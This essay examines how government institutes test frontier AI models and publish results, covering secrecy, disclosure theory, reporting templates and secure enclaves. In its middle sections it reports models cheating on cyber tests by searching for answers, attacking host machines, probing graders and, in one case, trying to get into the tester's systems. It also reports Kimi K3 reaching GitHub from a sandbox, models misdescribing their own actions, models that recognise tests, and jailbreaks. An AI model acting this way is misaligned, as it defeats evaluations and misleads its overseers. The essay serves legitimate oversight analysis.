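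A curve for Kimi K3 would help settle the argument. UK AISI published one for GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. NIST's page gives only Kimi K3's average at the limit. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since UK AISI put a 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46, and ten attempts with ten times as many tokens each would cost about $4,600.

UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again after Moonshot released it for download. The August revision of the joint page may include some of that work, but AISI's blog listed no separate result by late October. Outsiders with the hardware for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can rerun ExploitBench with a higher limit, but not "The Last Ones", because UK AISI hasn't released it.

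### Cheating pushes scores the other way

A low computing limit makes a model look weaker than it is, and cheating makes it look stronger. Two days before the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI published AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. It had used a second AI model to read the records of five models' cyber tests. All five had tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates over 475 runs each were:

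| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. In one case the testers had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's systems.

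These are attempts to cheat, and UK AISI believes that none of them inflated its published scores, because staff read the records by hand before publishing. It acknowledged that this assurance is limited because its AI monitor misses some cases, which also means the reported rates are minimums. Asking the models doesn't work well either, because they often failed to acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI also said that cheating had significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside government testing, the security company Xbow has seen its own AI agents do similar things, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

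Kimi K3 wasn't in the analysis, so nobody knows whether undetected cheating would have raised its scores more or less than the American models' scores. ExploitBench offers some protection against cheating because its grader sets new secret values for each check, so a model can't pass by repeating an old answer. Lee and Brumley also closed two loopholes they had found in early versions.

Grading errors can also make a model look less capable than it is. Generality Labs warns that if a model never submits its work, or the grading software fails, some versions of the test record a zero, just as they would if the model had failed the task. Its own version reports an error instead. Kimi K3's 32% suggests that the grader worked for most tasks, but only the run records would show whether any zeros arose this way.

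Researchers outside the institutes have found weaknesses in many public tests. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. In 323 of them, about 16%, a leading model that had seen only the task description could get a passing mark without doing the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 219 separate flaws in ten benchmarks. Both teams could do this because the tasks were public. There is no obvious reason to think that private government tests contain fewer mistakes, although their questions are harder for a model to look up.

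### The model that went to GitHub

Frontier Security, an American start-up, independently tested Kimi K3 using UK AISI's free Inspect software. In August 2026 a story spread that wrongly attributed the test to the British government and said the model had escaped from it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had got out of "a sandbox" (a closed environment meant to contain the model) from UK AISI.

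Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports that Kimi K3 explored its test environment and found that it could reach GitHub, which Frontier had expected the environment to prevent. The model then downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the answers, but did not attack anyone.

Frontier described this as both a leak in the sandbox and a sign that Kimi K3 lacked internal restraint. UK AISI called the claims "inaccurate and irresponsible", because users are responsible for setting up Inspect and UK AISI has published instructions for doing so. Frontier replied that it hadn't deliberately allowed internet access.

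UK AISI is right that this wasn't a failure of its own test, and the episode doesn't show that the July scores were wrong. The claim about restraint is also weak, since American models look up answers when they can. But other users need to know that a test can have internet access even when the user didn't mean to allow it. Anyone else who ran Kimi K3 with similar settings might have recorded a high score that measured its ability to find answers on GitHub. Generality Labs' version of ExploitBench, which also runs on Inspect, turns off networking in the settings it supplies.

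### Was CAISI fair to DeepSeek?

CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek raise a different suspicion, that the government wanted a particular answer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reported that the Trump administration ordered the 2025 comparison and then celebrated the results. This political interest is a reason to look closely at how the results were summarised, though it doesn't make the test wrong.

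NIST's finding on cost does not hold up very well under scrutiny. NIST said in its summary that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it based this on a single American model that cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. That is of little use to a buyer choosing among several American models. The finding on capability is stronger, because the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and by more than 20% of tasks in software engineering and cyber.

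In a 2026 report, NIST's CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two of the nine benchmarks it used had questions that no developer could have trained on. They were the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, which comes from outside the government, and PortBench, which CAISI built itself.

CAISI chose its tests in advance and used private questions, which is a good answer to a charge of bias. Keeping the questions secret also stops DeepSeek from gaming PortBench, but it means that outsiders cannot check whether the test is fair to models that behave differently, and DeepSeek cannot show that something is wrong with it.

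UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cyber tasks and found it comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even then. These results needn't match CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, because that estimate covers five subjects and UK AISI's figures cover one. But UK AISI used different tasks, has less interest in promoting American AI, and still found DeepSeek several months behind, which is better evidence of CAISI's honesty than any statement from the Commerce Department.

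### Could cleared experts do the checking instead?

Instead of publishing its evaluations, a government could have a few experts with security clearance check all of the work. This would catch some errors better than publication would. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* explains that a success rate shows what a model achieved but not how, and that the software behind these tests has many places where bugs can go unnoticed. NIST reported that when CAISI staff read the records of a 40-task cyber test, they discovered that GPT-5 had found solutions online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. A cleared reviewer with the full records could discover this, while an outsider with only the scores could not. The reviewer could also examine biology questions that nobody should publish.

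A few careful readers can also catch as many mistakes as a much larger number of casual ones. Suppose a casual reader has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake, and a cleared specialist with the full records has a 50% chance. Three specialists would catch it about 88% of the time, as would about 20 casual readers. This assumes that readers miss things independently, but three people with the same training and employer may well miss the same mistakes.

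| Possible error | Could cleared reviewers catch it? | What outsiders need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sums or conflicting figures | Yes | The full report |
| Too few attempts to support the conclusion | Yes | The number of attempts |
| A model that looked up the answers | Yes, from the records | The records of the runs |
| Tasks with loopholes | Some of them | The tasks, and plenty of time |
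| Too little effort to bring out the model's ability | Only by running the test again | The settings and access to the model |
| A simulation unlike real networks | Partly | A good description, and people who defend such networks |

Cleared reviewers are least useful when the error lies in what the testers never tried. They could see from the records of Kimi K3's ten attempts where the model stalled, but not what it would have done with better tools or ten times the tokens. Finding that out requires another run, preferably by people with different testing habits. Cleared reviewers would also be likely to miss the kind of flaws found in public benchmarks. Separate teams did a great deal of work going through thousands of tasks to find those flaws, and a small panel with other duties probably wouldn't attempt it.

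Governments can replicate some evaluations in secret. Two agencies could test the same model separately and compare results only at the end, which is probably the best available method for dangerous biology. This requires a second team and a second round of access, and both teams might still make the same assumptions about what an attacker would do.

Little of what is missing from the Kimi K3 assessment needs to be kept from the public. The flaws in ExploitBench are public and already fixed, so publishing the names of the American models, the number of attempts and the computing limit would give an attacker almost no useful information. It would also let anyone with the necessary hardware check the institutes' results.

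## Can safety claims be believed when the government's tests are secret?

Few people will ever rerun ExploitBench to check a government's results. Most will hear about a government test in one sentence from a company or a minister, and that sentence could be making any of these claims:

- A government tested the model.
- The test found no danger of a particular kind.
- The model is safe to deploy.

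Each claim is much stronger than the one above it and doesn't follow from it. Without public results, readers can't see which claim the evidence supports, so they can easily take a true statement that a government tested a model to mean that the model is safe.

### From "tested" to "safe"

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that the fact that a model was tested is weak evidence that it is safe. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that UK AISI attacked the model's safeguards in several rounds before launch and found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported and put the model on general release, although UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

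UK AISI had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including live feedback from the filters and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, so the result probably overstates how easily a criminal could do the same. But if OpenAI had announced only that UK AISI had tested the safeguards, the announcement would have been true, and most readers would have assumed that the safeguards held.

A test that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove that a model is safe. UK AISI found no confirmed case of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, sabotaging AI safety research without prompting. It advised caution about this result because in 3.2% of these test runs the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and because the tests covered a limited range of situations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

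The tested version of a model may also differ from the one on sale. UK AISI ran its hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5 on early versions of the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial network, but UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from this about the model's ability to attack such systems. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure may only mean that the testers needed better tools or more computing power.

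Tests without a common standard can't establish that a model is safe, but they can show that it is unsafe, because a working jailbreak is a real weakness however unusual the test that found it. An argument reported by Raconteur, that such tests can't establish either, is therefore too sweeping.

Safety also depends on who uses the model and for what. UK AISI doesn't assess a model's effects on particular organisations or industries, as Raconteur points out in its advice to companies buying AI. A hospital would still have to check whether the model gives its staff dangerous advice.

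The institutes have been fairly open about these limits. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described its evaluations as preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments", and said it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It did not guarantee developers that its feedback was accurate. It also lacked the capacity to test every released model, so the lack of a government test isn't a warning sign. The joint British and American reports that year included a similar caution.

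Ministers have described the tests less carefully than the institutes have. When the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. "Approve" suggests a judgment that the model was safe to deploy, which neither institute claims to make. Eight days later, a White House official said in the GPT-5.6 case that companies didn't need permission to release a model.

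### What system cards reveal about government tests

The public learns about many government tests from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Transformer observed that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

OpenAI's card has four sections on UK AISI's tests and never mentions CAISI. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also has four sections on UK AISI's tests and none on CAISI's. UK AISI took a few hours to find a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

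Transformer saw this as a sign that the British institute had been better at the work. The cards are weak evidence for that, because they can omit tests that took place. Anthropic said in June that the US government had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the card has no section on what the government found. It does describe tests by an unnamed "additional external partner", which rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust it had tested. That partner could be a government body or a private company.

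Only weeks earlier, in April, OpenAI had included sections on CAISI's biology and cyber tests in its card for GPT-5.5. The instruction to stop publishing is an obvious explanation for the change, if officials understood it to cover quotations in company documents. But three cards are too few to rule out that CAISI finished its tests too late to be included, or that the companies chose to leave them out.

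Developers also influence how the public hears about the British tests. Anthropic printed UK AISI's conclusions in the institute's own words, apart from inserting the models' names in brackets. OpenAI wrote summaries. For one subject, readers can compare OpenAI's summary with the institute's own figures:

| Share of runs with attempted cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, 9 July 2026 | 12% | 15% |
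| UK AISI's own study, 21 July 2026 | 12.6% | 11.4% |

OpenAI reports that the new model cheats less than GPT-5.5, while UK AISI reports that it cheats slightly more. UK AISI's difference is about six runs out of 475, which could easily be chance, and the two documents may draw on different runs. OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen the more flattering figures throughout. Its card lists GPT-5.5 as completing the network attack "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, whereas UK AISI had reported three. The lower figure makes the increase to the new model's seven look more alarming.

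How a test result is worded can matter more than the numbers. OpenAI wrote that during an impossible task GPT-5.6 ran code on an external service and triggered a security alert at UK AISI. In its own account, UK AISI also wrote that the model was trying to get into the institute's systems.

Readers can't make such a comparison for safeguards. By late October, UK AISI had listed no verdict of its own on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 among its publications, so the public knows about the institute's jailbreaks because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to report them. Both companies deserve some credit for publishing bad news about products they were about to sell, but outsiders can't tell what else the institute told them.

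A reader could also miss an unfavorable result that appears deep in a published report. In the summary at the front of its card, Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It had other evidence for this, including a public contest in which about 100,000 attempts on a similar system produced no universal jailbreak. UK AISI's partial success appears more than 60 pages later, where UK AISI also warned that the time it needed did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

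The developer's choice of testers also affects the public record. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI but gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI's findings usually reach the public, but it had no chance to contribute any before launch.

Some claims also depend on earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly from its earlier conclusion that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own misbehaviour. An outsider who can't check the judgment on Fable 5 will have difficulty checking the one on Opus 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at Simula, compared the Fable card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It set out to assess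 how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not to test the models.

### What silence tells the public

Economists have studied what to conclude when someone could publish a result and doesn't. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled sellers who know how good their product is and can cheaply prove it. In their models, sellers may stay silent but can't lie. In the simplest version, buyers end up assuming that every silent seller has the worst product.

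Suppose five developers have government safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the best. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume that each has the average score, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 therefore publish their scores. The silent ones now average 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, so buyers can infer its score.

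Security can stop this process by giving the holder of a good result a respectable reason for silence. In an invented example, a government completes 100 tests. Twenty have bad results, which never come out. The other 80 have good results, and officials withhold each of these for security reasons with probability *h*. The chance that an unpublished result is bad is then:

P(bad given silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*h*)

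| *h* | Good results published | Good results withheld | Bad results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 72 | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

Under blanket secrecy, when *h* is 1, readers learn nothing from a developer's silence, because they already knew that 20% of results were bad. A hospital that refuses any model with more than a 25% chance of a bad result would then accept all 100 models, including the 20 bad ones. When *h* is 0.5, it would avoid the bad models but also turn away 40 good ones. When *h* is 0, it would accept all 80 good models and avoid the 20 bad ones. Developers with bad results therefore gain the most from blanket secrecy.

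The security argument for blanket secrecy is that if officials withheld only the dangerous findings, an attacker could infer from each omission which model was worth misusing. Intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny even harmless claims for much the same reason. But the argument applies only where the finding alone would help an attacker, which is rarely true of a headline result about a model already on sale.

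The example assumes that readers know a test took place, the value of *h*, and the share of results that are bad. Outsiders know none of this for most of CAISI's work. Real reports also mix good and bad findings, and many readers don't ask what is missing.

The least realistic assumption is that bad results never come out. UK AISI has published alarming findings about American models, and developers have put others in their system cards. If officials withheld half of the bad results and half of the good ones, 10 bad and 40 good results would stay secret, and a secret result would again have a 20% chance of being bad. Silence is suspicious because someone may have decided on it after seeing the result. A publication rule fixed before the test would remove much of that suspicion, even if it kept many results secret.

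CAISI had published no full report on an American model for almost eighteen months before the June instruction, so its silence about these models was already hard to interpret. The instruction therefore changed what readers could hope to see published later more than what they could infer from the silence.

### Claims that a model is dangerous or a rival is behind

Officials can also exaggerate the danger by treating a specific weakness as proof that a model is too dangerous to sell. When export controls took Fable 5 off the market in June, the public had to judge between two incompatible accounts. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic maintained that the workaround gave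 access only to routine defensive work.

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a sensible point about who might find a jailbreak, but it doesn't show what they could do with one.

Disclosure theory gives some reason to doubt the official claim. An administration under public attack for its decision had good reason to show strong evidence if it had any. Security might explain why it didn't show the public, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing members of Congress who had offered to hear the answers in a classified session. For that audience *h* should be close to zero, so silence would be a much stronger sign that the administration had no such evidence.

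Claims about Chinese AI are easier to check because CAISI published the scores behind them. But in NIST's 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek report, Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That went well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. Those tests can't settle whether a business should use a French model, or even a different Chinese one.

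Officials also have different incentives here, because they benefit when a Chinese model does badly. In all five of its reports on Chinese models, CAISI rated them behind the best American ones. Even if every report is accurate, this pattern is weaker evidence that Chinese models lag if officials would have withheld a report on one that had caught up. UK AISI's own tests also found DeepSeek V4 Pro several months behind, which supports CAISI's finding on that model. But CAISI's eight-month estimate would have deserved much less trust if the government had announced it without the scores that NIST published.

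### When a bare verdict might be enough

One reply is that people often accept verdicts without seeing the evidence. Airline passengers, for example, don't read the test reports before boarding. Britain's cyber agency gave such a verdict when it confirmed that the secret cryptographic discovery was valid, and its word deserved more trust than a company's. If a competent agency says that it tested a model and found no serious problem, that should give people some reason to believe the model is safe, even when the details have to stay secret.

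How much an agency's clearance of a model should count depends on how often the agency would also clear a bad one. In another invented example, 20% of models are bad and the agency clears 95% of the good ones. If it mistakenly clears 10% of the bad ones, a cleared model has only about a 3% chance of being bad. If political pressure leads it to clear 60% of the bad ones, the chance rises to about 14%. If it clears 95% of the bad ones too, the chance is 20%, the same as before the test, so readers learn nothing from the verdict.

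Readers can estimate that error rate only if the agency publishes how many models it has tested, how many it has criticised, and which cleared models later turned out to have serious problems. Building such a record takes time. If an agency had cleared 30 models and none had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. It could be higher if some failures had gone unnoticed.

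UK AISI has part of this record. It has criticised the products of companies it depends on and published an account of its own failed containment in July 2026, so readers have some reason to think it would report a problem. CAISI has the expertise, and Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. But nearly all the criticism it has published since 2024 has concerned Chinese models, and outsiders can't tell how it treats an American model that performs badly.

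An agency's track record is also less useful if its independence changes. Khlaaf argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships", a standard that neither institute meets while it relies on developers for access. CAISI staff now reportedly answer informally to a White House office as well. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, which would give it some protection from political influence, according to Transformer. UK AISI isn't at arm's length from ministers either, since it is part of a government department and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties may help the institute get the government's attention, but they also give outsiders a reason to want evidence beyond its own assurances.

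The agency would also have to announce its verdict directly, naming the model version it tested and the dangers it looked for. The public heard CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards only second-hand, from Anthropic and an unnamed official. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on decisions about the model. A minister's announcement that the government has tested and approved a model may therefore not reflect what the testers concluded.

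## How can results be published without the dangerous details?

A government can divide an evaluation into parts and decide separately who may see each one and when. This lets it publish more than a verdict without releasing the complete record. Biology is a good test of this approach because its details stay dangerous the longest.

### One evaluation in four parts

Suppose a government institute tests the invented Model A for biological risk shortly before its release. The work has three parts:

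- With its safeguards off, Model A answers 150 private questions about laboratory problems and gets 93 right (62%). Virologists average 40%.
- One hundred people with no scientific training each try to write a laboratory plan. Experts judge 9 of 50 plans workable among people who have only the internet, and 14 of 50 among those who also have Model A, again without safeguards.
- Specialists attack the safeguards of the version meant for the public, and after six hours they find a way past them.

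The institute could divide the results like this:

| Who can see it | What it includes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at release | Model version, subjects, number of questions and attempts, total scores, human baseline, gaps in the testing | Helps buyers and scientists a lot and attackers very little |
| Everyone, 90 days after release | Whether testers got past the safeguards, and how long it took | The developer needs time for repairs |
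| Vetted researchers | The questions, the scores for each type of laboratory work, the attack on the safeguards | Needed to check the work, but could show an attacker where the model helps most |
| Only the testers and a few cleared officials, permanently | Marking scheme, correct answers, workable plans | These are instructions, and they won't go out of date |

The attack on the safeguards stays restricted even after the repair because it may work on other companies' models. Publishing the total score is the most debatable choice because it reveals that Model A beats virologists on these questions. But UK AISI has already reported that the best models exceed its expert baseline, so the finding would surprise few people.

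The public summary might read:

> The institute tested Model A, in the version its developer later released, to see whether it could help someone without scientific training with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. The developer switched off the safeguards for both tests. Model A correctly answered 93 of 150 private laboratory questions on a single attempt (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 69%). Virologists averaged 40%. In a separate study, 14 of 50 novices with Model A and the internet wrote a workable plan, compared with 9 of 50 who had only the internet. This difference of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% interval: −6 to 26). The institute did not test hands-on laboratory work, chemical weapons or the use of specialist biology software, and these results do not show that Model A is safe. The institute publishes safeguard results for every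 model 90 days after release. It is permanently withholding the answers and plans because they contain hazardous detail. Vetted researchers can apply to see the questions and more detailed scores. The developer asked for no other removals.

The sentence about safeguards has to be the same for every model. If the institute announced a delay only when its testers had found a weakness, attackers could infer from any such announcement which model had a weakness.

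A summary at this level can change expert opinion. METR (2026) described a real trial, a snapshot of mid-2025, in which AI seemed to help novices with individual steps in molecular biology but had no significant effect on whether they completed three core tasks. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several somewhat lowered their risk estimates without needing a protocol that would help anyone make a pathogen.

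### Templates that make omissions visible

An institute that writes its own summary can leave out whatever is inconvenient. A reporting template makes this harder because readers know what the summary should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed template for this subject, drawn up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

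An evaluator using STREAM starts by describing who might cause harm and how the tested ability would help them. The evaluator next states which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, preferably before running the test. In one of the template's examples, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would only mean that more testing is needed. The evaluator then describes the questions, how answers are marked, the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the number of runs.

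The template also lets the evaluator leave hazardous details out of the public report if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in writing. STREAM also asks for at least one sample question, with the dangerous parts redacted if necessary. The example McCaslin and colleagues wrote hides the pathogen, the trait to enhance and the laboratory steps, but still shows that the question requires a detailed procedure, that the hidden steps run to about 600 words, and that the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test.

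Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports included a sample question, gave full details of elicitation, or specified what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

One of their examples shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who saw just the two identical scores would have concluded, probably wrongly, that o3 was no better at virology.

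Using a template takes little work, since an evaluator can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so an institute could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test. It also fully covers only sets of questions or tasks, with preliminary guidance for studies like the one on novices. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety or security institute as the independent body that vouches for missing details. If that institute wrote the report, another body would have to vouch for them, because the institute would not be independent.

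### Delays with a date, redactions with a reason

A fixed delay works best if the institute sets it before the test and applies it to every model. If the institute published early whenever the safeguards held, readers would soon work out that a model with no published result after a month had probably failed. If the developer hasn't repaired the weakness after 90 days, the institute can still report that testers got past the safeguards, without explaining how. Otherwise, a developer could suppress the result by delaying the repair.

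Delaying publication hurts people who use the model in the meantime. Hendrix (2026), in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, argues that government records released late can arrive after the decisions they concern. Hendrix edits the news site Tech Policy Press and was supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the unpublished review framework, but his objection also applies to test results. A hospital that signs a contract for Model A in the model's first week would learn about the safeguards three months too late, and by then the developer might be selling a newer model. This is a strong argument against delaying all results, but a much weaker one against delaying a single finding that attackers could use immediately.

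Redaction also needs rules, because a blacked-out line could hide a pathogen's name or an embarrassing score. Section 22757.12(f) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets frontier model developers redact the safety documents they must publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

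This is a sensible minimum, but it has a large gap. Developers have to explain a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company could argue that even the explanation is too sensitive to publish. The subsection also doesn't require an outsider to check the redactions beforehand. In a legal commentary on the act, Martinez points out that a developer might also claim that other laws require it to protect someone else's trade secrets. Martinez adds that it is unclear which justifications would be enough.

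California gives readers at least some explanation of why text is missing, whereas the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, relies more on the regulator. Companies that sign the code give the regulator, the EU's AI Office, their full safety reports unless national-security law prevents this. They also publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety measures.

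Neither set of rules governs what UK AISI or CAISI publishes, but an institute could adopt both ideas by publishing a log of its redactions and giving the full record to an outside reviewer. In the Model A summary, the log is the final paragraph. The log takes little time to write, but someone has to check that the reasons it gives are true. Without that check, officials could make the log useless by writing "national security" beside every redaction.

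### Public tests with secret questions

An institute can publish a test's design, its marking rules and a sample question while keeping the real questions secret. Everyone can then compare the scores, and developers can't train their models on the answers. Such training is a real problem, though often accidental. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models.

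NIST launched a platform of this kind in July 2026, less than two months after CAISI was reportedly ordered to stop publishing. An organisation gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, a developer volunteers a model, and NIST runs the test in a closed environment. In its road map, NIST (2026) promised a public leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty, which is level 4 disclosure. The road map covers both commercial and academic models.

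So far the platform has little to do with dangerous capabilities. It started with three tests and results for one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the tests as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST eventually wants the platform to handle hundreds of tasks, including some that use sensitive but unclassified government data. A developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part, as it can with CAISI's own testing agreements.

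In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants CAISI to publish a "public tier" of frontier model evaluations alongside the government's classified process. Taylor helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and thinks it made a mistake by not placing testers inside the leading companies, though it lacked the money and access to do so. The public tier would start with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to provide evidence from these tests, much as they have relied since 1995 on a NIST programme for checking cryptographic products. The company Taylor runs, which develops AI with trustworthy outputs, might benefit from such a rule.

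One objection to publishing tests is that they show adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago, and that people trust the algorithms that protect federal systems because they are public. This argument supports publishing how CAISI tests for biological risk, but not the 150 questions. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Test questions are more like the key, because a test stops working once a model has learned the answers.

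Outsiders have found faulty questions in public benchmarks, but they can't do this when the questions are secret. For most subjects, an institute can publish some of its questions each year and pay experts to write new ones. Retired questions about pathogens may still be dangerous, so vetted reviewers need to check the biology questions instead.

### A secret test on a secret model

If the institute sends secret questions to the developer's servers, the developer could also read them. If the developer instead hands over the model, the institute has to guard it from thieves and foreign governments. A secure enclave avoids both problems. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents in memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read them.

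Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use one:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip.
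3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
4. The developer uploads the encrypted model and the code to run it, and the institute uploads its questions and marking code. Either side can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
5. Both sides review what they can see and approve the run.
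6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose beforehand, and shuts down.

If everything works, each side has strong evidence that the agreed software ran and that the other side didn't see its secrets. They still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer protected its keys and isn't colluding with the cloud company. The enclave also can't verify that the questions were good or that the developer sells the same model it uploaded.

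The first trial with a government institute was very small. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined worked with UK AISI and Anthropic, using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that the trial had not protected any real confidential material.

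In trials in 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. The research institute AVERI tested the same model with unused questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects that included biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

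Those trials still required a lot of trust in Google. It owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the enclave's signature. The testers could not inspect everything, because some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. A government testing for dangerous capabilities should probably insist on a cloud company other than the model's developer, or at least an independent signature check.

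Slower computation is a minor problem, because the chipmaker Nvidia puts the slowdown at under 5%. Lawyers and code reviewers add far more time. Flash Lite also ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Because both sides must approve the code before each run, enclaves suit fixed sets of questions better than red teaming, where a specialist may want to try a new idea every few minutes.

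If testers keep a model's dangerous answers secret from its developer, the developer will find it hard to fix the model. The testers could describe the problem afterwards, but that would give away part of the test.

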